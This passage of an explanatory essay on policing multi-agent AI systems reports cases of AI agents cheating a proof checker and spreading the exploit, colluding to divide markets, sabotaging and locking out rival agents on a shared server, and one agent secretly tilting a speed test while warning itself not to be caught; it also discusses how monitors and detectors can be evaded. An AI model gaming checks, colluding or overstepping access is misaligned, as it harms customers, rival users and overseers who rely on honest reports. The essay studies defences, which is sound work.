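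Agents do not seem to choose peer punishment when they write their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents deliberated over the rules of their own simulated society. They proposed many penalties, all to be imposed by an overseer or the simulation itself, and never proposed that agents punish one another at a loss to themselves. A central enforcer spares the agents that loss, which may explain the preference.

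### Whistleblowers without power

In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (lead author Davide Paglieri, according to the technology site tbreak). They had asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical problems, some simple and others unsolved conjectures. The agents played researchers at a scientific conference (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library to which the system added every accepted proof.

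The instructions forbade cheating and warned that attempts to bypass the checker would earn no credit. After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to make the checker accept submissions that did not prove the required results. The library published these submissions like any others, so agents looking for good techniques found the cheat. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to pass the checker on the remaining 34 problems.

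The scoring rules rewarded cheating. The first accepted submission locked a problem permanently, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to another agent's false proof. The 34 remaining problems probably included most of the hardest, on which honest work was unlikely to earn credit anyway. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, recounts that some agents gave up honest work after repeatedly losing problems this way.

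The threatened penalty did not deter the agents for long. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes an agent that saw others cheat without consequence and decided the warning "now appears to be a bluff". In the deterrence condition, the agent had revised its estimate of p to zero.

Nine agents cheated readily and five more joined after holding back. Another 24 refused and tried to stop the cheating, and 62 never noticed. One objector warned others privately, filed formal complaints and stopped work until somebody restored the contest's integrity. Another tested the flaw, announced it on the public board and left the simulation. Others demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed a sounder checker.

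Passing on the cheat was a form of collusion, and the whistleblowers helped the public by refusing to join in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But in that case, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent reported the others or tried to stop them, perhaps because agents were unlikely to find the message board the others used unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

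The 24 whistleblowers failed even though they outnumbered the 14 cheaters. Nobody read the messages in the complaint channel until the researchers did so after the run. The complaints led to no penalties, as with those sent to the management address in the vending-machine simulation. Kumari reports that the agents also could not remove a false proof, block another agent or reopen a problem.

The remaining ways to act against cheaters hurt the agents that use them rather than the cheaters. A punishment token takes 1 from the agent that uses it and 3 from its target, but an agent that boycotts a race for credit only gives up its own chances and leaves the cheaters with one fewer rival. Undecided agents may even have learned from warnings on the public board that the cheat worked.

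The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. However, all the agents ran on the same model, and the setting may have encouraged objections, since a scientific conference has well-known standards of honesty and the instructions explicitly forbade cheating. One agent that objected guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test alignment. Agents that suspect a test may report cheating more readily than they would in ordinary work.

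### Cutting off a rule-breaker

The DeepMind researchers do not think a better checker would be enough, because agents would keep finding new flaws. They also argue against stopping agents from communicating, because the cheat was exposed through the same library that had spread it. According to Clark, they recommend graduated sanctions and ways to resolve conflicts. The Next Web traces the approach to Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources.

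Graduated sanctions start small and become heavier with repeated offences. On a platform for agents, they could limit access to tools and computing power. An agent might lose its right to add to the shared library after a first upheld complaint, its access to the proof checker after a second, and its computing time after a third. Losing access to the checker prevents an agent from submitting false proofs even if it dismissed the threat of sanctions as a bluff. Removing access also works on an agent that owns nothing, and it reduces second-order free-riding because filing a complaint costs far less than buying enough punishment to deter someone.

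The platform then has to decide how many complaints are enough to suspend an agent. In the DeepMind experiment, requiring a majority of all 100 agents would have failed, because 62 noticed nothing. Requiring ten complaints would have let the whistleblowers act, but it would also have let the 14 cheaters suspend any honest agent they chose. Only a threshold between 15 and 24 would have let the whistleblowers suspend agents without letting the cheaters do the same. An operator cannot know in advance how many agents will cheat or report cheating, and a deployer that runs many agents could file as many complaints as it liked.

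False accusations would be a problem even if every accuser were sincere. Suppose each of the 100 agents has one agent reviewing it, and reviewers miss one cheater in ten and wrongly accuse one honest agent in ten. With 14 cheaters, they would catch about 13 and also accuse about 9 of the other 86, so about 40 percent of the suspended agents would be innocent. If two reviewers had to agree, the share would fall to about 7 percent, assuming their mistakes were independent, but agents running on the same model probably share many of their mistakes.

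Accusations about mathematical work are unusually easy to check, so a platform could require every complaint to include a test that anyone can repeat. A complaint about a poor translation cannot meet that standard. In such cases, a short, reversible suspension does less damage than taking away an agent's work or deposit. Speed also matters, because the cheaters in the DeepMind experiment finished the problems in only 27 minutes.

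Fear of retaliation could keep agents from reporting one another. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, about 31 percent of the cooperative models' explanations for their sanctioning decisions mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment, even though agents' labels changed, making a punisher hard to find again. The fear may have been exaggerated, since in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, agents that received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. But on a platform where agents keep their names and can suspend one another, a cheater could retaliate against an accuser by filing its own complaint. The platform could hide the accuser's name from the accused but keep a record of it, so false accusers would still risk a penalty.

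Agents can also use complaints to harm competitors. If management in the vending-machine simulation had acted on Sol's complaint about Opus, Sol might have removed a competitor. In a race like DeepMind's, an agent would benefit from having a rival suspended for even a few minutes. *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, a study of human players, predicts that sanctions will not raise contributions when players punish in order to win. The token game also allows punishment for this purpose, since the agents could see their rank and an agent that spends 1 token to take 3 from a rival gains 2 tokens relative to that rival.

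A deposit on each complaint would discourage abuse. If a false complaint succeeds one time in ten and success is worth 9 to the accuser, a deposit of 1, forfeited when the complaint fails, cancels the expected gain. But if one in five honest complaints also fails, an honest agent loses 0.2 on average by reporting, which makes second-order free-riding worse. A reward of more than 0.25 for each upheld complaint would make up for this, though the deposit would have to rise slightly because false complaints would occasionally earn the reward too.

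Ostrom's approach also calls for participants to make their own rules, which is riskier in a market than in a research project. If sellers could vote to cut off a rival's tools, they could ban price cuts and suspend any agent that made one. The operator would have to prevent the agents from making some rules, or peer enforcement could give a cartel the penalties it otherwise lacks.

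## An automated enforcer with published penalties

An operator can also write the rules itself and have software enforce them. In *Institutional AI*, a January 2026 paper, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such an enforcer on pairs of firms run by language models. The firms could raise their profits by dividing a market. This cooperation harms customers, so the enforcer succeeds when it makes the firms compete.

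### A market that two firms can divide

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. The experiment had two firms and two goods. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival, and could make at most 100 units in total per round.

The design comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), in which agents divided the market although they could not talk to each other and nobody had told them to collude. Each firm spends $40 to make a unit of its cheaper good and $50 to make a unit of the other. The price of each good is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it that the two firms make. The table shows two outcomes calculated from these figures. Under competition, the firms are at the market's Nash equilibrium, where each makes whatever earns it the most given the other's output. In a divided market,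 each makes only its cheaper good.

| | Competition | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Units a firm makes of its cheaper good | 47 | 60 |
| Units it makes of the other good | 27 | 0 |
| Price of each good | $63.33 | $70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |
| Concentration | 0.54 | 1 |
| Specialisation | 0.27 | 1 |

Dividing the market earns each firm $356 more per round. Either firm could then earn another $200 by making 20 units of its rival's good, which would cost the rival $600 and lower that good's price to $60. Dividing the market is therefore a social dilemma, and the firms can sustain the division only because they meet again and can retaliate.

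The last two rows give the experiment's measures of collusion. Concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' shares of a good's output. It is 0.5 when two firms split the output evenly and 1 when one firm makes all of it. Specialisation is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two goods divided by the mean. It is 0 when the firm makes equal amounts of both and 1 when it makes only one.

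Firms with different costs specialise somewhat even when they compete, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count only concentration and specialisation above the competitive level. In the table, full division puts concentration 86 percent above that level and specialisation 267 percent above it. They sort each run into a tier from 0, where neither measure exceeds the competitive level, to 4, severe collusion. A run reaches tier 4 if concentration exceeds the competitive level by more than 80 percent, if specialisation exceeds it by more than 150 percent, or if concentration exceeds it by more than 50 percent and specialisation by more than 100 percent.

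### How the enforcer works

Before the first round, the enforcer publishes a rulebook, a file that lists every status a firm can have, every permitted change of status and every penalty. For example, one rule requires firms to choose their quantities independently. If the evidence suggests that a firm has not done so, its status changes from "active" to "warning".

Each round, a detector checks the public market history for four signs: firms changing their output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating the market for a good, and a firm concentrating on one good. The detector is an ordinary program that uses fixed thresholds and no language model. It opens a case when the history crosses a threshold.

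A second program, the controller, acts on the case. It can change the firm's status only in ways the rulebook lists, and only if the current status and any waiting periods allow it. It records each decision and the evidence in a log that it can add to but not delete from. The log also includes a digital fingerprint of the rulebook, a code that would change if anyone altered the file, so an auditor can check which rules were in force.

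Each firm then reads a notice in its prompt that lists the firm's status, its rival's status and how to return to good standing. The enforcer never changes the quantities a firm chooses.

| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None beyond the public notice | Expires if the evidence improves |
| Fined | 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Sustained good conduct or credits |
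| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires |

A firm earns a credit for two clean rounds in a row and can spend it to lower its fine by one step. It can hold up to three credits, and they lapse over ten rounds. It gets no relief while concentration is above 0.65.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the enforcer around the deterrence condition, with the extra profit from collusion as the gain. The detector determines the chance of a penalty, and the fines and suspensions determine its size. Firms learn what to expect from the notices. In the example, the gain is $356 and the lowest fine on a divided market is 35 percent of the round's $1,800 profit, or $630. That fine deters if the enforcer catches at least 57 percent of collusive rounds. The required share falls to 26 percent if the fine is 75 percent of profit, and to 20 percent if the fine is all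 of it. A firm can nearly always pay, because apart from the $200 minimum a fine never exceeds the round's profit. But that cap also means that no fine on this scale deters collusion if the enforcer catches fewer than one collusive round in five.

Suspension costs a firm more, about $7,200 in competitive profit over five rounds, but in a market with two firms it leaves customers with a monopolist. With the figures above and a limit of 100 units, the remaining firm would do best to charge $72.50 for one good and $77.50 for the other, which is worse for customers than the cartel.

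### Why the penalties start small

Grim trigger punishes a single defection permanently, so it allows no recovery from an error. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) contrasts it with graduated sanctions, where the first penalty serves mainly to inform the offender. An agent that misread the rules can correct itself after a small penalty, and one that the detector flagged by mistake loses little. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a version with a counter that rises with each defection and can fall over time. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to avoid even a lightly punished first offence, because it raises the penalty for the next one.

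This reasoning applies only to agents with memory. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, treats penalties as containment for agents without memory. Limiting how often such an agent can act slows the damage even if the agent learns nothing. The agents in the Cournot experiment saw the previous 30 rounds and kept their own notes between rounds, so the penalties could influence their plans.

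A free first warning also creates a loophole. Two firms could divide the market until the warning arrives, compete until it expires and then divide the market again, without paying a penalty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the weaknesses that future tests should look for.

### What the enforcer changed

The experiment compared three conditions: no governance, a written prohibition in the prompt, and the enforcer. Both firms ran on the same model in three of the six model set-ups and on different models in the other three. Each set-up had 15 runs under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

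| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Excess specialisation (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Firms' total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

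The enforcer lowered the mean tier in every set-up, while the effect of the prohibition varied.

| Models | Mean tier with no governance | Change with the prohibition | Change with the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
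| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |

If the enforcer made no difference, all six set-ups would move in the same direction only one time in 32. Firms on different models colluded about as much as firms on the same model, so mixing models did not prevent collusion in this market.

The threat of penalties was seldom enough, and the enforcer had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It turned down another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. On average, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round, so firms kept their early gains. Even the largest fines did not always work. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 by round 25, including a fine of $1,442, and faced a penalty rate of 100 percent, but still had no clean rounds.

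Part of the improvement may come from advice instead of incentives. The notices told firms to "diversify across commodities", and diversifying lowers both measures of collusion. The written prohibition banned specialisation that leaves each good to one firm but did not advise firms to diversify. A fourth group that received the notices but paid no fines would have separated the two effects.

The tiers also measure how far the firms divided the market, not how much customers paid. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. With the figures used above, each good would sell for $57.50, less than under competition, but the run would still count as severe collusion. The main results do not include prices. The fall in profit probably reflects the fines as well as stronger competition.

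Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so it is unknown how often the enforcer punished innocent firms. They set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare, which meant missing some early collusion. Some honest conduct resembles the signs that the detector looks for. Two competing firms with equal costs would make equal amounts, so their outputs would stay similar round after round. If one firm stops making a good, the other dominates that market without having done anything. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls this difficulty of tracing a joint outcome to one agent the attribution problem. It warns that overly aggressive sanctions could also discourage useful cooperation.

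Markets with two firms may make an enforcer seem more necessary than it is. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents raised prices by 22 percent with two agents and 36 percent with three, but by only 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

### Why the written prohibition failed

The prompt prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and stated that somebody might monitor the firms' decisions. It also instructed the firms to maximise long-run profit. Firms that ignored the ban faced no penalty.

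Experiments in which firms set prices instead of quantities have produced mixed results. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) used a small DeepSeek reasoning model in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93. The agents charged $1.67 on average when told only to maximise profit. When they were also told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.90 and earned less. The same instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, which suggests that the small model had misunderstood them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used fairly small models, so a ban might work better on stronger ones.

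*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with a financial penalty, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents given the prompt that led to higher prices averaged 0.57. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24. A penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge lowered it to 0.08. Each figure comes from only seven runs.

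Garra's agents did not know the penalty formula. They saw only their reduced profits, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Therefore, agents that can learn from many rounds may not need published penalties. Publishing them helps new agents and lets outsiders check the enforcer.

The form of the penalty also affects prices. Garra based it on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A fine that takes a share of profit has a weakness similar to a fixed fine's. A firm that expects to lose 35 percent of its profit whatever it charges still earns the most at the price that maximises its profit before the fine. Such a fine can persuade firms to stop colluding, but it does little to lower the price if they continue.

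Riemer and colleagues also tried fines, set by a language model they called a warden, but the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, whereas collusion accounted for about 18 percent of the firms' profit in the version without fines. These fines were too small to satisfy the deterrence condition, so the result is not evidence against fines as large as those in the Cournot experiment.

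### Logging, revision and veto

An enforcer can also intervene without imposing fines. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, 2026) tested three such methods on pairs of pricing agents. The first only logged the agents' decisions, the second asked an agent to revise its price once, and the third vetoed prices that broke the rule.

No method was best for every model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while the request for a revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three methods. Based on the models' notes, Anto and Vazquez attribute these differences to how each model interpreted the rule. In their account, DeepSeek treated the price limit as a target to undercut, Claude treated the lower price as something it had discovered about the market, and GPT-5.4 mini treated the limit as a boundary and kept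 its price just under it.

An agent that stops just short of a limit complies with the rule, but customers still overpay if the limit is above the competitive price. The Cournot enforcer has a similar gap because its rule for granting relief accepts concentration of up to 0.65, about 21 percent above the competitive level in the example. Concentration in runs with the enforcer averaged 18 percent above the competitive level. Some firms may have settled just inside the limit, though the average is not enough to establish this.

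The enforcer helped in all six of its set-ups, perhaps because it used fines and Anto and Vazquez did not. But the two experiments also used different markets and models, so they do not show whether fines made the difference. An operator would need to test its rules on the models its users deploy, and repeat the tests when those users switch models.

### Who writes the rules and who checks the enforcer

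In the Cournot experiment, the researchers wrote the rules, using trial runs to choose the fines and credits, which they fixed before collecting the main results. A platform operator would have the same power to write rules for its users, and one that also sells on its own platform could set thresholds that catch its rivals.

Agents that write their own rules may reject the ones they most need. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports on agents that shared a fishery, wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to keep everyone alive, the advantage disappeared. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, and then voted them down.

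Idowu and colleagues recommend separating those who run the agents from those who police them. For example, a team that tunes agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also suggest outside audits and a human with the power to suspend agents. Public agencies rotate their staff so that regulators do not adopt the views of the industry they oversee, and a platform could rotate its monitoring systems for a similar reason. These proposals come from human institutions, and Idowu and colleagues did not test them on AI agents.

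Anyone with the rulebook and the log can easily check whether each penalty followed from the rules. Checking whether the thresholds were right is harder, because an auditor needs to know what competition would have looked like. The researchers could calculate this because they had set the costs and demand themselves, but Idowu and colleagues point out that new markets for AI agents may have no such baseline.

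An overseer that is itself an AI model can read messages and recognise conduct that no threshold covers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found that when an overseer agent reprimanded sellers, they coordinated less and sent much shorter messages. Sellers also sent emojis, which Agrawal and colleagues class as either open or secret collusion. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might manipulate an AI overseer or collude with it. Nobody can persuade a fixed program to be lenient, but firms can learn its thresholds and stay below them. The enforcer could publish its penalties but keep some audits random, which would make evasion harder.

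### Harm that leaves no trace in the data

Two firms can raise prices without dividing the market. Suppose in the example each firm makes 35 units of the good it can produce more cheaply and 25 of the other. Both goods then sell for $70, as in a fully divided market, and each firm earns $1,550, compared with $1,444 under competition. Yet concentration and specialisation are both below their competitive levels, so the run would fall into tier 0. Depending on its threshold, the detector might register that the firms' outputs stayed similar, but none of its four signs covers total output or price. The written prohibition banned holding back output, but the enforcer had no means of detecting it.

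Adding prices to the detector would close this gap but could not prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains that collusion depends on how firms would react to a price cut. Two firms charging a high price form a cartel only if each would punish the other for undercutting, and prices alone do not show whether they would.

Agents' written reasoning is not a reliable substitute. Riemer and colleagues altered their model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. Its pricing moved from almost competitive to strongly collusive, but another model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. Seven models used as judges also failed to track the change. Anto and Vazquez compared agents' private notes, public justifications and a fixed-format disclosure field. Some public justifications omitted strategies that appeared in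 the notes, and sometimes the notes omitted the strategy too. The disclosure field was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable.

An enforcer could instead test an agent directly by showing it a price cut from an invented rival and seeing whether it retaliates. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) recommends such tests alongside statistical checks on prices, but warns that the tests need more computing power and may fail if an agent recognises them. Riemer and colleagues want agents to pass behavioural tests like these before they make market decisions.

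Another approach is leniency for a cartel member that reveals the collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, in which the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by reporting the others. For pricing agents, they describe a proposal by Banerjee that would guarantee the revenue of the first firm to cut its price if its rivals then cut theirs to punish it. The guarantee removes the threat that keeps firms in the cartel. If it works, every firm expects the others to cut prices first, the cartel collapses and the regulator never has to pay. Agents might abuse a reward for confessing by taking turns to collude and report. Leniency also assumes that the agent knows it is colluding, which an agent that learned to charge high prices by trial and error may not.

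## Quotas and access limits on shared computers and networks

Operators of shared computers have an easier task than enforcers looking for cartels, because they can limit how much each agent takes without proving why it took it. In the 1980s, engineers worked out how to share networks among selfish users. Their methods depend on telling users apart, which is harder when the users are AI agents.

### Two experiments on shared machines

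Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one of the company's experiments, in which agents working side by side managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote background programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

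An agent that asks more often than its rivals is more likely to be asking when a place becomes free. If all of them ask constantly, none has an advantage and the system is kept busy rejecting requests. According to Anthropic, agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of a program the same name. Copies of one model may therefore all start flooding a crowded queue at once, whereas some people would wait patiently.

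Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents running on the same model had four hours to rewrite a program on a shared server. Each had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the server and disguised their own work.

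Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and recorded how the conflicts ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a solution. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still going on after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

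Even agents running on the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, often locked the others out at first, then reversed this and negotiated. In the successful episodes, agents realised that their rivals had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They removed their harmful code, sometimes with written apologies, and asked for a human to step in. However, Mythos 5 faced only copies of itself, so the 98 percent figure does not show that it could reach a truce with a model that keeps escalating.

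### Sharing a queue equally

Computer networks send data in small pieces called packets, which switches hold in a queue until the outgoing line is free. If a switch sends packets in order of arrival, a computer that sends more packets gets a larger share of the line's capacity. In *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, Nagle (1985) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma and to the overgrazing of common land.

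Nagle showed that such a network can stop delivering anything. Each packet has a limited lifetime, after which switches discard it. When packets arrive faster than a switch can send them, the queue grows until packets reach the front with almost no lifetime left. They then expire at the next switch, so the lines are busy but no data arrives. Anthropic's agents behaved much like the telephone equipment Nagle mentions that rapidly redials busy numbers, which Brazil had to prohibit.

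Nagle distinguishes three kinds of remedy. Users can agree to hold back, but such agreements tend to break down as the number of users grows. An authority can order good behaviour, which works if that behaviour is easy to define and monitor. Or the operator can change the rules so that restraint is in users' own interest. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on common practices, and notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. By Nagle's reasoning, the forum would become less reliable as more agents joined.

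Nagle preferred to change the rules, using a method now called fair queueing. The switch keeps a separate queue for each sender and takes one packet from each in turn, skipping empty queues. A sender that floods the switch only lengthens its own queue. A sender does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting, which gives it a turn in every round with the shortest delay.

Suppose a computer has 100 job slots an hour and serves ten agents. Nine of them send 10 requests each, and one sends 90. If the computer fills its slots in proportion to the 180 requests, the agent that sent 90 gets 50 slots and each of the others gets about 5.6. With a fair queue, each agent gets 10 slots.

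Under the proportional rule, the other nine agents would do better to flood the queue too. If all ten send 90 requests, each gets 10 slots, the same as if all had sent 10, but the computer has to process 900 requests instead of 100. Equal shares remove this social dilemma. The gain from flooding in the deterrence condition falls from 40 slots to zero, so the operator needs no penalty and does not have to decide whether an agent meant harm.

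A fair queue also wastes less capacity than a fixed quota. Suppose that on a quiet day five of the nine modest agents need only 4 slots each and the other four need 10. A quota of 10 per agent would leave 30 of the 100 slots empty. A fair queue would give those nine agents everything they asked for and give the remaining 40 slots to the agent that wants 90. *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) defines this as max-min fairness. Nobody gets more than they ask for, the smallest share is as large as possible, and the same rule then applies to the remaining users and capacity.

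Demers and colleagues also corrected a flaw in Nagle's method, which counted packets without regard to their length. If A sends packets of 1,000 bits and B sends packets of 100 bits, taking one from each in turn gives A ten times as much of the line. Their version imagines a switch that sends a single bit from each queue per round, and calculates the round in which each packet would be finished. For a packet of length P that arrives in round R, this is

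F = max(F′, R) + P

where F′ is the finishing round of the same sender's previous packet. The real switch always sends the packet with the lowest F next. If A and B both start in round 0, A's first packet has an F of 1,000, while B's packets have 100, 200, 300 and so on. B therefore sends about ten packets for each one of A's, and both get the same share of the line. The operator of a job queue could apply the same formula with processing time in place of length, so that one enormous job would not count the same as one tiny job.

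Shenker, in *Making Greed Work in Networks*, analysed what happens when every user of a switch pursues its own interest. Let the switch handle one packet per unit of time on average, let r be the rate at which one user sends packets, and let T be the total rate of all users. If the switch serves packets in order of arrival, the average number of that user's packets in the system is

r / (1 − T)

This number depends on everyone else's behaviour. Shenker compares it with a rule called Fair Share, which is similar in spirit to fair queueing. With N users, the number then never exceeds

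r / (1 − Nr)

as long as Nr is below 1. For example, suppose that one of ten users sends at a rate of 0.05. If the others push the total up to 0.95, serving in order of arrival leaves this user with an average of 1 packet in the system, and at a total of 0.99 it has 5. Under Fair Share it has at most 0.1 in both cases. A cautious agent therefore does not suffer because others are greedy.

This protection does not guarantee the best possible use of the switch. Users differ in how much they mind delays, and Shenker proves that no rule in a broad class can always lead selfish users to an outcome where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Fair Share does so when all users have the same preferences. Copies of one model with similar tasks may come close to that condition, so the similarity that makes them flood a queue together might do less damage under a rule like Fair Share.

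### Who counts as one user

An equal share per user is fair only if the operator can tell users apart. Suppose the flooder in the example registers under nine names and sends 10 requests under each. The computer now counts 18 users and gives each 100/18, or about 5.6 slots.

| Rule | Flooder's slots | Slots for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to requests | 50 | 5.6 |
| Equal shares, one name each | 10 | 10 |
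| Equal shares, flooder uses nine names | 50 | 5.6 |

A sender that floods the network can recover everything that fair queueing took from it by posing as many senders. Nagle noted that a malicious computer could do this by putting false source addresses on its packets, but he treated it as a matter of network security and left it aside. Shenker observes that users can also take more than one share without bad intentions, when a program opens several connections to speed up its work.

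Demers and colleagues considered several definitions of a user, each with a drawback. Giving each program a share encourages people to start more programs, and giving each computer a share leaves too little for a machine that serves many people. They chose to give a share to each pair of sender and recipient, which they judged the best compromise.

AI agents make the choice harder because an agent can often start copies of itself or hand work to other agents. A limit per deployer would cover all the copies, but a company whose agents serve a million customers needs more capacity than a hobbyist with one agent. The operator would also have to know which deployer is responsible for each agent, and identity systems for trading agents have the same problem.

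The operator could also charge for each name. In the example, a second name would raise the flooder's share from 10 slots to 200/11, or about 18.2. Each further name adds less, so a fee worth slightly more than 8.2 slots would deter the flooder from registering any extra names. But an honest agent would also have to pay the fee, leaving it with less than 2 slots' worth of value from its 10. A refundable deposit would be cheaper for honest agents, but also for the flooder unless the operator could show that several names belonged to the same agent.

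### Permissions, locks and arbiters

The three agents on Anthropic's server disagreed about what it should run. A fair queue would not have settled that conflict, because agents with equal processing time could still have overwritten one another's work.

Separate permissions would have removed the means of sabotage. Each agent could have written its version in its own area of the server, without permission to change anything elsewhere, and a person could have chosen which version to deploy. Such limits work only if agents cannot change them. In the experiment, an agent running on Mythos Preview noted that it had administrator rights and could use them to cut off the others.

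Agents that are kept separate build less on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game, and measured how many of their proposed changes became part of the shared program. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their proposals, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents completed a large share of their proposals while also doing substantial work on files that other agents had written.

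The agents chose this division of files themselves, and it is unclear whether it made the result worse, since all the games were bad. But the results suggest how an operator might set permissions. Strict separation would suit models that conflict whenever they share files, but it would stop a model like Sonnet 5 from collaborating in ways it handles well.

A lock lets agents share a file by allowing only one of them to change it at a time. An agent takes the lock, makes its changes and releases the lock, while any other agent that wants to change the file waits. This prevents agents from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but the waiting can slow them down. If ten agents each need the same file for six minutes an hour, the lock is always in use and any delay holds up all the others. Two agents can also block each other permanently if each holds a file that the other needs. Operators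 often let locks expire after a set time to prevent this, though an agent may then lose its lock halfway through a change.

Locks would have done little to resolve the conflict among the three agents on the server. Whichever agent held the lock could have installed its own version, and the next agent to hold it could have replaced that version an hour later. The agents had incompatible instructions, so they needed an arbiter to decide which to follow.

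Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 pieces of open-source software for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent acted as arbiter, ruling on whether each reported flaw was real and new. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way. They built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, so the arbiter did not prevent useful collaboration. However, the arbiter had a fairly clear question to answer. If it had to choose a programming language, it would have to guess unless it knew what the deployers wanted.

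Giving one agent the title of chief executive may not be enough. In the game experiment, one version of the instructions told all the other agents to take assignments from a "CEO", but this made little difference. The role existed only in the instructions. An arbiter on a shared server would need the power to carry out its decision, for instance by being the only agent allowed to deploy a version.

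In several episodes, agents running on Mythos 5 settled their conflict by agreeing to test all three versions for speed and keep the fastest. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it warned itself not to be caught doing so. The two losers accepted the result and gave up on their instructions. Anthropic counts such an episode as a truce in its figures, even though one agent had helped to tilt the contest that left those instructions unfulfilled.

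Asking a human avoids this, but work stops until the human answers, and an agent that asks about every small conflict is not much use. Anderson describes a related difficulty for developers. An agent should stay focused on its task and resist pressure from other agents, but training it too hard to do so may make it overeager, and a small mistake in its instructions could then lead to a serious conflict.

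### Crawlers on Wikimedia's websites

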